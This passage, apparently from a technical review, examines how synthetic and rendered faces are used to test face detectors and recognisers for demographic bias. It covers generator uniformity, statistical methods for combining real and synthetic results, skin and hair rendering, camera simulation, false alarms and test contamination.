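On passport photos, the ethnic groups hardly differed for any recogniser. On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false match rate, while European faces had almost no false matches. For System C on CCTV stills, the Afro-Caribbean rate was 3.4 times the average (95% interval 1.6 to 5.9). When all groups shared one calibration, the mean shift in the log10 likelihood ratio across seven recognisers ranged from +0.33 for Indonesian faces to −0.41 for Northern European faces, which is more than a fivefold difference in the likelihood ratio.

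Image quality explains little of the effect of ancestry. When Geradts corrected the scores of different-person pairs for quality, gender, age, glasses and similar attributes, the effect fell only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. Newer recognisers weren't fairer. The newest, AdaFace KP-RPE, had the best Cllr on the undegraded scenes and the CCTV stills but the largest spread on video, 0.81.

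The good result on passport photos may be partly due to how Geradts built the collection. Step 3 removed people who looked alike in their passport photos, but not those who looked alike only in blurred stills, so it removed many of the pairs most likely to cause false matches in the passport photo test.

The recognisers largely agreed on which groups had the most false matches, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 on video. But they were all tested on the same faces, so a fault in those faces could have skewed all their results.

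### The same recognisers on real faces

Geradts first used the 65,351 photographs of adults in FairFace, a collection with seven race categories. FairFace doesn't record who is in each picture, so Geradts could only measure false matches, assuming that any two pictures show different people unless they are near-duplicates. System C's false match rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times the median, compared with 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces and 0.3 times for White faces.

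The rank correlation between the groups' false match rates on synthetic and real faces was 0.75 for the undegraded scenes and 0.57 for the CCTV stills. The 95% interval for the undegraded scenes runs from 0.36 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. The CCTV figure may be too low, because Geradts didn't run System C on degraded FairFace pictures and so apparently compared blurred synthetic faces with sharp real ones.

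Two other collections, BFW and RFW, record who is in each picture, so they also allow a check of the LRs. These are the averages for six open-source recognisers, with false match rates relative to the average:

| Group | BFW, false match rate | BFW, LR shift | RFW, false match rate | RFW, LR shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian | 1.70 | +0.38 | 1.14 | +0.12 |
| Asian | 1.41 | +0.16 | 1.07 | −0.12 |
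| Black | 0.72 | 0.00 | 1.63 | +0.10 |
| White | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.13 | −0.11 |

Geradts concludes that synthetic faces reliably show the direction of the bias. Both collections support this for Indian and White faces. The evidence for Black faces is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because their LR shift on BFW was zero and their false match rate there was below average.

The size of the bias varied much more. The LR spread was 0.77 to 1.17 on BFW, depending on the recogniser, and 0.21 to 0.36 on RFW, against an average of about 0.75 on synthetic faces. Geradts attributes the small spread on RFW to its good image quality, which keeps the scores of same-person and different-person pairs far apart in every group. The close match with BFW may be partly a coincidence, because the synthetic figure is the difference between the extremes of 18 narrow groups, while BFW has only four broad ones.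 Four similarly broad groups of synthetic faces would probably have had a smaller spread, and the synthetic test would then have understated the bias on BFW.

The highest group's false match rate was 33 times the lowest group's on synthetic video, but only 3.2 to 3.9 times on FairFace pictures degraded to CCTV quality. Such ratios are unstable when the lowest rate is close to zero. Even on the original FairFace photographs, System C's ratio rose from 8.7 to 15.7 when Geradts made the rule for discarding near-duplicates slightly less strict.

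Geradts also tested whether a laboratory could calibrate a recogniser on synthetic CCTV stills and use it on real surveillance images. The real images came from SCface, which has 130 people, most of them Croatian. Geradts first adjusted each score for how strongly the questioned image resembles strangers in general:

adjusted score = (score − m) / d

Here m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that image's scores against 600 synthetic faces of mixed origin. With this adjustment, the synthetic calibration had a Cllr of 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 of a calibration trained on SCface. Geradts chose this combination after trying several, so the result needs to be confirmed on other images.

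A variant that calculates m and d from only the 100 most similar faces reduced the LR spread on synthetic video from 0.75 to 0.37. But on SCface it gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1, compared with 0.5% for the simpler adjustment. A laboratory that tested only on synthetic video would have had good reason to choose the variant, even though it was less safe on SCface.

### When generated people look too much alike

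Geradts removed lookalikes from the people generated by Z-Image-Turbo, which eliminated 70% of the West African candidates but only 26% of the Northern European ones. The generator may have made West African faces too similar, but the face recogniser ArcFace R50 may also be worse at telling them apart. To separate these explanations, Geradts compared the average similarity within each synthetic group with the average within the same group of real FairFace pictures. The synthetic faces were generally too similar, and the excess similarity was about twice as large for non-White groups as for White ones. Recognisers scored both the real and the synthetic faces, so their own bias should largely cancel out, which leaves the generator as the likely cause.

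A small increase in similarity between faces greatly increases false matches. Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so that 0.1% of pairs exceed it. If a generator makes one group's faces slightly more alike, raising their mean score by 0.3 standard deviations, 0.26% of pairs exceed the threshold. In a group whose mean is 0.3 standard deviations below the original mean, 0.035% do. The first group then has 7.5 times as many false matches as the second, even if the recogniser treats real faces from both groups equally well.

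The problem is worse if nobody removes lookalikes. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) treats every generated image as a different person, so it counts any match as false. If a generator produces almost the same face twice, even a perfect recogniser will appear to make an error. This can easily happen when the descriptions are similar. Geradts generated "twins" from the same description with a different random seed, and the recognisers accepted 47% to 66% of their passport pairs as one person.

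Other generators have also produced less variety for some groups. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) tested 1,000 images per race from the generator SDXL and found that White faces varied the most. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared three newer generators in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced lighter and more uniform skin tones than the other two, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced the widest range.

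To see how much the choice of generator matters, Geradts gave 1,008 of the descriptions to a second one, FLUX.2 [klein]:

| | Qwen-Image-2512 | FLUX.2 [klein] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity of different people | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Excess uniformity, non-White relative to White groups | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Rank correlation of groups with real faces | 0.75–0.82 | 0.36–0.46 |
| LR spread, all people | 0.70–0.94 | 0.37–0.48 |
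| LR spread, without near-duplicates | 0.83–1.00 | 0.52–0.65 |

FLUX made faces look more alike, but more evenly across groups, and the measured bias was about half as large, or closer to two thirds without the near-duplicates. Geradts concludes that the generator affects the size of the bias but not its direction. The rank correlations support a more cautious conclusion, because a tester who had used only FLUX would have ranked several groups in the wrong order.

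### Faces that the software didn't find

The face detector's settings affect which images a recogniser test covers. With its default minimum distance between the eyes, System C found no face in 22% of the images, mostly CCTV stills and video with small faces. Lowering the minimum from 0.10 to 0.015 reduced this to 3.3%. For the open-source recognisers, Geradts used the SCRFD detector, which on its own found no face in 14.9% of images. Adding a second detector for those images reduced the failures to 3.4%.

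A test that leaves out the images in which the software found no face can make a recogniser look much better than it is. Suppose a recogniser fails to match 10% of large faces and 40% of small ones, and 22% of the faces are small. Its overall failure rate is 16.6%, but a test that leaves out all the small faces will give 10%. The test will also miss most of the difference between groups, which Geradts found mainly in CCTV and video images. Geradts recommends that laboratories report the detector's settings and the share of faces it failed to find in each group. This information also matters when comparing synthetic and real faces, because a detector that misses 22% of one set and 3% of the other leaves sets with different mixtures of easy and hard images.

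### Rankings are more reliable than rates

Someone who only wants to choose the best recogniser may need an accurate ranking rather than accurate error rates. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 recognisers on 12 collections of synthetic faces and seven standard collections of photographs. For the two best synthetic collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, the rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with those from photographs. Rankings from different photograph collections agreed with each other only slightly better, and for some measures no better.

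The error rates themselves matched less well. When the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000, the share of same-person pairs that a recogniser rejected differed from its share on the photographs by an average of 12 percentage points for MorphFace and 11 for Vec2Face. Some of this is noise, because each synthetic test had only 3,000 different-person pairs, so the threshold depended on the three or so most similar pairs. Accuracy, the share of all pairs classified correctly, differed by about 3 points. This can be more than a recogniser's entire error rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where most recent recognisers are close to 100% accurate.

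Even the rankings are reliable only on some collections. The two collections designed for testing did worst, with average rank correlations of 0.03 for SynMulti-PIE and −0.52 for ControlFace10k. Collections more similar to photographs didn't always give better rankings. CemiFace had a lower Fréchet distance to the photographs than MorphFace or Vec2Face, but its rank correlation was only 0.65. The 24 recognisers also differed widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than a few similar products.

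SynMulti-PIE had looked more promising in its first test. In *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021), Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel used StyleGAN2 to create it in imitation of Multi-PIE, a set of studio photographs. They compared six recognisers under changes of light, expression and pose, using 64 people from each set. Of the 18 error rates on synthetic faces, 12 were within 5 percentage points of the rate on photographs. But when expressions changed, three neural networks wrongly rejected 44% to 50% of synthetic same-person pairs, compared with 14% to 16% on photographs.

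Colbois and colleagues attribute the difference in error rates mainly to generated people who look too much alike. They set the threshold to allow one false match in 1,000. Lookalikes raise the threshold needed to hold that rate, so the recogniser rejects more pairs of the same person. Too little variety can therefore increase either false matches or false rejections, depending on how the tester sets the threshold.

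### Estimating a real miss rate from both kinds of image

Synthetic images alone may give the wrong rate, and photographs are expensive, but a tester who has some of both can combine them. For n scenes, the tester needs a photograph and a matching synthetic image. For another N scenes of the same kind, a synthetic image is enough. Let y be 1 if the detector misses the face in a photograph and 0 if it finds it, and let s be the same for a synthetic image. The estimated real miss rate is:

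estimate = (1/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)

The first term is the miss rate on the large synthetic set, and the second corrects it by adding the difference in miss rate between the photographs and their matching synthetic images. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 500 photographs (10%) and 40 of the 500 matching synthetic images (8%). In 30 of the 500 scenes (6%), it misses both. It also misses 8.6% of 50,000 other synthetic images. The estimate is 8.6% + (10% − 8%) = 10.6%. This is higher than the 10% from the photographs alone because the 500 scenes were apparently slightly easier than average.

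The synthetic images don't have to be accurate. If a flaw in the renderer adds 5 points to the synthetic miss rate, the first term rises by 5 points and the second falls by 5, so the two changes cancel. But the matched scenes have to be a random sample of the scenes the tester cares about, and the other synthetic scenes have to follow the same distribution, which rules out images from a failure search.

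The variance of the estimate is:

Var(estimate) = Var(y − s)/n + Var(s)/N

In the example, y − s is 1 for the 4% of pairs where the detector misses only the photograph, −1 for the 2% where it misses only the synthetic image, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0596. The variance of s is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The standard error is therefore:

√(0.0596/500 + 0.0736/50,000) = 0.0110, or 1.10 percentage points

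With the photographs alone, the standard error would be √(0.10 × 0.90/500), or 1.34 points. Reaching 1.10 points without synthetic images would take about 746 photographs, so the 50,000 synthetic images replace roughly 250 photographs. An unlimited number of synthetic images would only reduce the standard error from 1.10 to 1.09 points, because the remaining error comes from the 500 pairs.

The gain depends on how often the two results disagree. ISU-Test's 89% agreement leaves 11% disagreement. If the detector in the example had the same miss rates but disagreed on 11% of pairs, the standard error would be 1.49 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the synthetic images. A weight λ avoids this:

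estimate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) Σ sⱼ − (1/n) Σ sᵢ]

With λ = 1, this is the same as the first formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the photographs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight and the resulting variance:

λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(y, s)/Var(s)

Var(estimate) = Var(y)/n × (1 − N/(N + n) × ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results for photographs and synthetic images. For the two cases above, the standard errors in percentage points are:

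| Disagreement | Correlation ρ | Photographs alone | λ = 1 | Best λ | With the best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 0.64 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 11% | 0.33 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 0.36 | 1.27 |

### Prediction-powered inference and its uses

Survey statisticians call the version of this method without a weight the difference estimator, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. In simulation research, the correction is called a control variate, a quantity that varies with the one of interest but is easier to obtain. Machine learning researchers reinvented the idea in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true measurements with many predictions from a model. A follow-up, *PPI++* (2023), added the weight.

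The best weight makes the estimate at least as good as one from real data alone, but only in large samples, because the tester also has to estimate the weight. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues cite a result that the method helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.045 with 500 pairs and 0.24 with 20. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning a test. The number of real measurements needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², so a correlation of 0.64 would save about 41% of the photographs.

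Adding simulated tests to real ones has reduced variance greatly in some cases and very little in others. Luo and colleagues tested cars in real traffic and in a simulator that reconstructs the same drives from recordings. At intersections, the real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Combining 138 real drives with 781 further simulated ones reduced the variance of the average by 83%. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance hardly changed.

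They then used 50 of the robot's 200 real trials to train a network to predict the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They write that matching the final precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real trials. But the variance fell by only 6%, which is equivalent to running about 6% more trials. The 38% figure apparently excludes the trials used for training.

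Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 pairs of real and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.72, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. That is about half the reduction the rule of thumb predicts, probably because they used wider confidence intervals that are guaranteed to hold in small samples. The reduction was over 20% at a correlation of 0.59 and zero at −0.05. The guarantee also assumes that the objects in the extra simulations come from the same distribution as the real ones. The team met that condition only approximately, because they had about 120 real objects and took the extra ones from a separate 3D library.

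The method can be used to test image classifiers without any synthetic images. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, estimated the accuracy of five classifiers from a few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones, using each classifier's own confidence in place of the missing labels. Getting equally precise estimates from labelled photographs alone would have required about 50% more of them.

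The main obstacle for faces is the lack of matched pairs. The generated people in Geradts's study have no real counterparts to photograph, so the formulas above can't correct its error rates. *X4Val* (2026) may avoid this problem for robots by training a network to predict real results from unpaired real and simulated tests. For faces, a tester could also create pairs by scanning and photographing real people, or by using a diffusion model to edit real photographs.

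A tester comparing groups has to make the correction separately for each one. If a generator makes West African faces too similar and Northern European faces less so, an average correction will leave part of the generator's bias in the result. Five hundred pairs per group may be enough to measure a miss rate of 10%, but not a false match rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a tester would expect only 0.5 false matches in 500 comparisons of different people, and would need 20,000 comparisons per group to expect 20. Two hundred people can form almost that many pairs, but the comparisons would not be independent.

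## What does a rendered test leave out?

### Scenes nobody modelled

A failure search can only find failures that its scene parameters and 3D models can produce. If none of the models includes a veil, the search will never render one, however well the search method works. Suppose a tester renders 3,000 random faces from these models and the detector finds them all. The miss rate for faces generated this way is then probably below 0.1% (the 95% upper bound), but the miss rate for veiled faces could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

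How much this matters depends on how many faces in use are unlike those in the library. If c is the share of faces that the library covers, then:

miss rate in use = c × (miss rate for covered faces) + (1 − c) × (miss rate for other faces)

With c = 95% and a miss rate of 1% for covered faces, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%.

McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor rendered a single head with nothing in front of it. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* mentions occlusion and the number of faces as things a simulation could also vary. Microsoft's documentation gave a limit of 64 faces per image, which a test with a single head can't check. In a crowd, faces also overlap, and a detector may draw one box around two neighbours. To add scars, an artist has to make new skin textures and sometimes a new head shape. A library may also lack ordinary features such as baldness. Xiang and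 colleagues traced some of RetinaFace's errors on men to missing hair, and a test without bald heads would not have revealed this.

The best way to find gaps in a rendered test is to start from photographs taken where the system will be used. The tester draws a random sample, tries to describe each face using the test's parameters and models, and counts the faces that don't fit. If 14 of 200 don't fit, the test can represent about 93% of the faces in use. The tester can then add the most common missing items and test the rest with photographs. People have to find the faces in this sample, because a detector that misses veiled faces would leave them out of the count. Even if all 200 faces fit, the test could still be unable to represent up to 1.5% of the faces in use.

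### How often each condition occurs

The same hand-checked photographs can show how common each condition is. In this invented example, two detectors might be used at a passport gate or on a street at night:

| Condition | Misses, detector A | Misses, detector B | Share of faces at the gate | Share of faces on the street |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facing the camera, bright | 1% | 3% | 90% | 15% |
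| Facing the camera, dim | 6% | 5% | 6% | 25% |
| Turned away, bright | 12% | 9% | 3% | 20% |
| Turned away, dim | 40% | 30% | 1% | 40% |

Detector A misses 2.0% of faces at the gate and 20.1% on the street. Its miss rate in each condition is the same in both places, but the mix of conditions differs. Detector B misses 3.6% at the gate and 15.5% on the street, so A is the better choice for the gate and B for the street. A test with equal numbers of images in each condition would give miss rates of 14.8% for A and 11.8% for B, and a buyer who relied on it would wrongly install B at the gate.

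The tester needs to know what share of faces has each combination of conditions, not just each condition. If half the faces are dimly lit and half are turned away, Detector A would miss 20.5% of all faces when the two halves are the same faces, and 9% when they have no faces in common.

Rare combinations of conditions can have a large effect on the miss rate. At the gate, only 1% of faces are both turned and dimly lit, but they account for a fifth of detector A's misses. If their true share were 3%, with correspondingly fewer bright frontal faces, the overall miss rate would be 2.8%. A sample of 200 photographs can't reliably distinguish 1% from 3%, so the tester needs a larger sample.

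Groups can also differ in how often they appear in each condition. If an entrance is dark at night, a detector that misses more faces in the dark will miss night-shift workers more often than day-shift workers, even if its miss rate in each condition is the same for everyone.

### Skin and hair models built for pale people

If a detector misses a dark rendered face, either the detector or the renderer may be at fault. Published graphics research gives good reason to suspect the renderer. *Countering Racial Bias in Computer Graphics Research* (Kim, Rushmeier and colleagues, 2021) found 19 graphics publications that showed only white people as evidence that a method could depict human skin. Another 41 showed only straight or wavy hair as evidence that a method could depict human hair, and just two attempted tightly coiled hair. *The Racial Character of Computer Graphics Research* (Kim, Schor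 and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the pattern in a systematic review of the field's leading conference and journal.

Much of the research on rendering skin is about subsurface scattering, in which some light enters the skin, scatters and comes out a few millimetres away. This softens shadows and makes pale skin look translucent. In dark skin, melanin absorbs more of this light, so translucency matters less and surface shine matters more. A renderer that only darkens the texture of a pale skin model can get both the translucency and the shine wrong.

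In a face only 36 pixels wide, many errors in light scattering will disappear, but errors in the overall lightness of the skin or the outline of the hair will still be visible.

Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *True to Tone?*, compared rendered skin tones with photographs. They took portraits of 827 people, estimated each person's skin colour in four ways, and applied it to a MetaHuman, a ready-made digital person for Unreal Engine. With two ways of recolouring the skin and three lighting set-ups, this gave 19,848 renderings. To compare tones, they used the individual typology angle, which decreases as skin gets darker:

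ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*)

L\* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b\* measures how yellow the colour is. The median error rose from 12° for the lightest of six classes to 49° for the darkest. Most renderings of the darkest faces ended up in a lighter class.

The renderer's bias is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Two of the three set-ups used studio lights that differed from the light in the photographs, so even a perfect renderer would have produced different colours. When Schneider and colleagues reconstructed the light of the original photograph, the median error for the darkest class was 11°, compared with 54° under a frontal light. The same error in lightness also changes the angle more on dark skin. With b\* at 15, making skin 5 units too light changes the angle by about 5° if L\* is 72, but by about 15° if L\* is 40.

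A face that the tester has set to the darkest tone may look medium brown in the image. This would make the test too easy and could hide a real weakness. Testers should therefore measure skin colour in the finished image instead of relying on the setting.

They can also check the renderer against measured skin:

1. Choose a measured reflectance spectrum R(λ), which gives the share of light that the skin reflects at each wavelength λ.
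2. Calculate what each colour channel of the camera should record under a known light, by adding up R(λ) × light(λ) × sensitivity(λ) over all wavelengths.
3. Render a flat patch of the matching skin tone under the same light, and read its colour before any camera processing.
4. Compare the two colours, and repeat this for many light and dark tones.

*The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides 15,256 suitable spectra from 2,113 people. But the archive includes nobody living in Africa, though 145 of its subjects are African, according to *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*. The instruments measured small patches of skin under diffuse light, so this check covers colour but not shine or shadows. *Hyperspectral Imaging Database of Human Facial Skin* (Gomes, Nascimento and Linhares, 2024) provides spectra for every pixel of a face, but for only 29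 people.

Comparing renderings with matched photographs tests the whole chain, including the detector. Suppose a detector misses 12% of dark-skinned faces and 4% of light-skinned faces in renderings, but 6% and 3% in photographs of the same people in the same poses and light. The gap is 8 points in the renderings and 3 in the photographs, so rendering has added 5 points to the gap.

Skin rendering has recently improved. In *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization*, Marquez-Balduque, Rodríguez-Pardo and Lopez-Moreno (2026) projected stripes of light onto the faces of 45 people from across the ten-step Monk skin tone scale. A program then adjusted the scattering distance, a setting used in game engines, until the rendered skin matched the photographs. The match was slightly better for the darkest range than for the lightest on PSNR, a measure of pixel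 error (29.7 compared with 28.6, where higher is better), but worse on SSIM, a measure of structure (0.50 compared with 0.62, where 1 is perfect). Pixel errors tend to be smaller in dark images because the pixel values are smaller, so the PSNR result is weak evidence of equal quality. The researchers also note that photographs of darker skin contain more noise relative to the signal, which makes the fitting harder.

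Hair models have improved too. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed a method for simulating curls with a radius of about 5 mm, much tighter than earlier curly-hair models were designed for. *Curvature Space Editing of Highly-Coiled Hair* (Shi, Bertails and colleagues, 2026) added tools for stretching, shrinking and reshaping such hair. Testers can also download free 3D models of Black hairstyles from the Code My Crown project, which co-creator A.M. Darke describes in SIGGRAPH's *Examining the Full Diversity of Human Features* (2024).

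Scanning real people is a less reliable way to add hairstyles missing from a rendering library. *GeomHair* (2025) reports that 3D scans often fail to capture the fine detail of very curly hair. *Im2Haircut* (2025), which reconstructs hair from a single photograph, has trouble with very curly styles because its synthetic training set has too few hairstyles. A tester who scans people to make matched renderings may therefore get the least accurate copies of the people whose hair is already missing from the library.

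### What the camera does to the light

A rendering usually shows a scene as an ideal camera would record it. *Synscapes* (2018), which presents a collection of rendered street scenes, warns that without a realistic virtual sensor, it is hard to know whether a detector missed a pedestrian because of a real weakness or only because rendered images differ from real ones.

Noise affects dark skin more because dark skin reflects less light. In the example with L\* values of 72 and 40, the lighter skin reflects about 44% of the light and the darker about 11%. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N, and the electronics add further noise r:

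signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

If r = 5 and a pixel in a dim room collects 100 photons from the lighter cheek and 25 from the darker one, the signal-to-noise ratios are 8.9 and 3.5. In a room 16 times as bright, the ratios are 40 and 19, and the noise is hardly visible on either cheek.

Rendering a large head and shrinking it also usually gives a cleaner image than a camera would produce of a distant person. Shrinking a large image averages out most of its noise, but a face that is only 36 pixels wide when the camera records it gets no such averaging. JPEG compression then works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and only four or five of these fit across the face.

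*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which JPEG compression reduced face recognition accuracy most for people with darker skin, wide noses, curly hair or monolid eyes. The paper itself studies newer compression methods that use neural networks. At very low file sizes, these methods tended to lighten the skin of African faces, and standard measures of image distortion did not reveal the problem. Neither result is about face detection, but a detector given these lightened images does not receive the person's real skin tone.

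Cameras can also overexpose pale skin. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, studied police photographs of women and found many pictures of white women so overexposed that they lost facial detail. Two photographs of the same white woman received lower similarity scores, on average, than two of the same African American woman. The gap was 47% smaller in the 1,000 pairs per group whose two photographs were closest in brightness. The photographs in these pairs may also be alike in other ways, such as when the police took them, so brightness may not explain the whole reduction. Wu, Albiero and Krishnapriya (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, found more false matches when both photographs were underexposed or both overexposed.

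More detailed 3D models don't solve this problem. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026), a study of detecting flowers and pods on cowpea plants, distinguishes a gap in scene content from a gap in image formation and closes the second by processing the images after rendering. For faces, a tester could add a camera in these steps:

1. Save the rendering as linear light values, before the program converts it for display. *VALERIE22* (2023) does this for street scenes.
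2. Add the effects of the lens, such as blur, darker corners and coloured fringes.
3. Set the exposure from the image, as a real camera does. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) simulates cameras that measure the brightness of the whole image and others that give more weight to one part of it.
4. Add noise that depends on how much light each pixel receives. *SNIC* (2025) calibrates this noise on real cameras and measures the rest from "dark frames", taken with no light reaching the sensor.
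5. Apply the camera's white balance, noise reduction, sharpening and brightness curve.
6. Save the image at the camera's resolution and JPEG quality.

The tester has to choose how to set the exposure. Suppose a camera adjusts each image to an average brightness of 18%, and a face fills half the image in front of a wall that reflects 18% of the light. In separate images, faces that reflect 44% and 11% will then appear at 26% and 14%, so automatic exposure shrinks a fourfold difference to less than twofold. If the background is instead a window five times as bright as the wall, the faces will appear at 12% and 4%, and the darker one will be almost black.

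Keeping the exposure fixed while darkening the skin isolates the effect of skin tone, while letting the exposure adjust predicts what will happen with the installed camera. Both tests are worth running because the tester can reuse the same saved renderings.

The simulated camera needs checking too. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compares an object detector's performance on simulated and real images. There is some evidence that camera effects affect how well detectors work. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) added blur, noise, exposure and colour changes to synthetic training images, which reduced the domain gap for detecting objects in street scenes. That experiment was about training, so it doesn't show how much the same effects would change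 a test result.

### Images without a face

A test that contains only faces can't measure false alarms. A useless detector that reported a face at every position and size would never miss one. McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor counted only misses, so reporting faces where there were none would not have worsened a service's score.

Most detectors give each box a confidence score and report only boxes above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more faces but causes more false alarms, so a comparison based only on misses favours the supplier with the lowest threshold.

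Even rare false alarms add up. A camera that takes one picture per second produces 86,400 a day, so if one empty picture in 1,000 causes a false alarm, an empty corridor will produce about 86 a day. Finding no false alarms in a test on 3,000 empty images is still compatible with that rate. Showing that there is at most one a day would take about 260,000 independent images without a single false alarm. With a fixed camera, false alarms tend to come in runs, because a coat on a hook that looks like a face at nine o'clock will probably still look like one at ten.

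The simplest remedy is to render every room without the head as well. The tester can then add the backs of heads and objects that might be mistaken for faces, such as masks, statues and patterned curtains. The rear views in the 2018 test would have been useful for this. The rules should state in advance whether a face on a poster counts as a face.

Photographs are usually better than rendered images for estimating the rate of false alarms. Real rooms contain far more clutter than a 3D library, and photographs without people need no labels for age or skin tone and raise few privacy problems. Rendering is more useful for finding the cause of a false alarm, because the tester can remove one object at a time until the detector stops reporting a face.

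### Training on the test's own models

McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor said they would release their virtual head and room and might retrain detectors on synthetic images to reduce bias. Both plans are reasonable, but a supplier who trains a detector on the released head makes the test easier without necessarily improving the product. The detector may learn that head's nose and hairline, or the look of the renderer's skin. This can also happen by accident if the supplier and the tester both use MetaHumans.

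Suppose a detector misses 20% of faces in each of three sets: the published heads, new heads from the same renderer, and photographs. After an update, it misses 4% of the published heads, 12% of the new heads and 18% of the faces in photographs. The miss rate on the published heads has fallen by 16 percentage points, but only 2 of those points carry over to photographs. Another 6 come from fitting the detector to the renderer, and the remaining 8 from fitting it to those particular heads.

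To prevent this, testers should keep some heads, hairstyles and rooms secret. New images of a published head are not enough, even from new angles, because the detector may have been trained on that head. For generated faces, new random seeds are not enough if the supplier has trained on images from the same generator, so the tester should use a different one. Even a secret set may not stay secret, because an auditor who tests a commercial service sends it every image, and the supplier may be able to keep them.

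Keeping the test images secret prevents other researchers from checking the test. A tester can publish some of the images immediately and the rest when a new set replaces them. The new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so the tester should run an unchanged open-source detector on both. If its miss rate rises from 5% to 8%, the new set is harder, and a similar rise for a commercial detector doesn't mean the product has become worse.
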